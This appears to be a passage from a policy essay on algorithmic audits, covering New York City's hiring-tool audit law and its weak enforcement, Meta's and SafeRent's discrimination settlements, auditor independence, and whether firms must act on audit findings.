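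Only two of these laws require both an outside auditor and publication. Liu recommends tying audit dates to movements in the market, but none of the laws does this. Firms also know the annual deadlines in advance, which matters if a deviation is deliberate. US bank regulators' SR 26-2 sets no timetable.

### How many New York employers posted an audit?

New York City began enforcing its law on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers that autumn. The students acted as job seekers and searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes in total, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students had missed, which produced two more reports.

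Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit report and 12 (about 4 percent) had posted a notice. Four of the other 124 employers in the sample had also posted a report. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The sample came mainly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants. It also covered only the first few months of enforcement. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, which still seems very few for a city with so many employers.

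### Why silence is hard to interpret

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer with no posted audit may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Two employers can use the same software to score applicants, yet only one may need an audit. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 percent each, needs one. It would not if it gave the score 30 percent and the interview 40 percent. Applicants cannot see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this discretion as unfettered.

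Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for it. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have kept an audit private, sent its notices only by email or post, or put the documents where the students could not find them. The employer would be breaking the law in only some of these cases.

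This makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. Fourteen audits would mean 70 percent compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used tools that the law covers, but 7 percent if 200 did.

Asking the employers did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

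Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but a published impact ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

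Wright and colleagues would remove most of the discretion by covering any system that turns an applicant's data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to send their reports, in a standard format, to a single public repository. Anyone could then see whose audit was more than a year old.

### What the published audits leave out

The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. This is poor evidence that New York's hiring tools are mostly fair, because employers with bad results had the most reason not to publish. Auditors in the companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8.

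The published figures also exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

Leaving out people whose sex or race is unknown can change an audit's result, as the city's own worked example shows. A tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.84. The calculation excludes 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall just below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that tools with acceptable published results could often fall below four-fifths once missing data are taken into account.

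They also criticise the required measures for not matching how employers use the tools. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate while the required ratio is still 1.

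### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the department had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. The department had also received few complaints.

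Few complaints could mean that there were few violations or that complaining was difficult. The New York State Comptroller, who audits local agencies, tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

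The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, including problems with the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Even if half of these were harmless, the department would have missed most of the rest. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review covered only employers that had taken some step to comply.

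Wright and colleagues write that the law does not give the department power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers have their tools audited each year, which it had not been doing routinely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

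The department may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The paper is a law firm's warning to its clients, and it is too early to know whether more employers will post audits as a result.

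### Meta: a check every four months

A court settlement can supply much of what New York's law lacks, including a numerical target and a named reviewer with a right to information. In June 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a federal case alleging that it broke the Fair Housing Act in how it targeted and delivered housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty then available under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* More importantly, Meta agreed to change how it shows these advertisements.

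While a housing advertisement is running, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who see it with everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria (the eligible audience) and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer together. For example, if women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but get 42 percent of the views, the variance is 8 points. Targets agreed in January 2023 required that, by the end of that year, the variance be no more than 10 points for 91.7 percent of advertisements by sex and for 81 percent by estimated race or ethnicity.

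Meta reported its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta and the government had chosen together. The Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify the results, and that the court would settle disputes about this. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the applicable targets from January 10 to April 30, 2023, and reached the same result in its next four reports, which covered every period through August 2024.

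In 2023, Meta's reports came about a month after each period ended, and Guidehouse's came about a month after that. A shortfall large enough to show up in the figures would therefore have taken about four months on average to be discovered, two until the period ended and two more for the reports. With annual reports and the same reporting delays, it would have taken about eight months.

The checks covered only what the parties had agreed to measure, and left out advertisements with fewer than 300 views. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also objects that Meta could meet the targets by "leveling down". If the eligible audience is half women, and an advertisement gets 1,300 views from men and 700 from women, the variance is 15 points. Meta could bring it to zero by cutting the men's views to 700, without showing the advertisement to any more women. The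 paper does not establish that Meta did this.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta welcomed Guidehouse's first report and announced plans to extend the system. Meta later applied it voluntarily to employment and credit advertisements, but the settlement's targets covered only housing. The settlement provided for court oversight only until June 2026, after which Meta would have less reason to meet the targets.

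### SafeRent: one check before use

SafeRent Solutions sells scores that landlords use to choose tenants. Rental applicants who used housing vouchers sued the company, claiming that its score discriminated against them. Under a settlement that a federal court in Massachusetts approved in November 2024, a third party must validate any new screening score before SafeRent uses it.

The timing of this rule suits deliberate changes, because a new score can't affect tenants until someone has checked it, whereas Meta's reviewer could find a problem only after the advertisements had run. But a single validation can't catch drift that happens later as rents and incomes change. A stronger order would also require regular reports after the score is in use.

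### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In New York City, the employer or the tool's supplier normally hires the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or supplier, or who has a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since that would disqualify every paid auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason not to upset the client.

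The Digital Services Act sets tighter limits on auditors. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still pays the auditor, and according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, there is no consensus on what makes an auditor independent.

Payment probably affects auditors' findings, judging from a 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues of environmental audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.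 The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

Whoever hires the auditor can also influence the audit's scope. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process. The rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could therefore choose the auditor who plans the least thorough audit.

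In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it lets a firm claim compliance it has not achieved. They cite, for example, a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google's services several times during the same period. They explain that such assessments measure a company against its own goals, which are easier to meet than an outside standard.

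The main reply to such criticism is that even a narrow audit creates a record. Because of New York's law, Gerchick and colleagues had 116 reports to criticise, and the Comptroller had published audits to recheck. One employer took down its report, but others had already archived it, so its low ratios are still available. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need these tools at all.

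This is a good reason to keep narrow audits, but it doesn't justify letting employers present them as proof of fairness. A researcher who knows what an impact ratio of 0.95 leaves out can still learn from it, but a job applicant is more likely to think it means the hiring tool is fair. The published summary should therefore explain the main exclusions in plain language.

### Who has to act on a finding?

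New York City's audit law does not require employers to take any specific action based on an audit's results, according to the city's guidance. An employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.5 can post the result and keep using the tool, though laws against discrimination still apply. The department that enforces the audit requirement refers discrimination complaints to a different city agency.

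Voluntary audits have the same weakness. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, led it with a partner at Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. Their final report, in 2020, harshly criticized several of the company's decisions. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. Goodman and Trehu point out that the company was not obliged to adopt any.

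EU law goes further. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has one month after receiving an auditor's recommendations to report how it will carry them out. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. The algorithmic trading rules require firms to fix any deficiencies they find in their annual assessment. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider with reason to think its system breaks them will have to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

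SafeRent's settlement gives the company an even more direct reason to act, because it can't use a new score until the score passes an audit. With most other audits, the system keeps running while people argue about the findings.

None of these provisions requires a firm to reconsider the decisions its system has already made. An employer that repairs a biased hiring tool does not have to contact the applicants it wrongly rejected. Betterment's clients were due payments from its $9 million penalty, but a lost job is harder to restore than a lost tax saving. If an annual audit finds the fault, many of the applicants will have lost the job to someone else months earlier.
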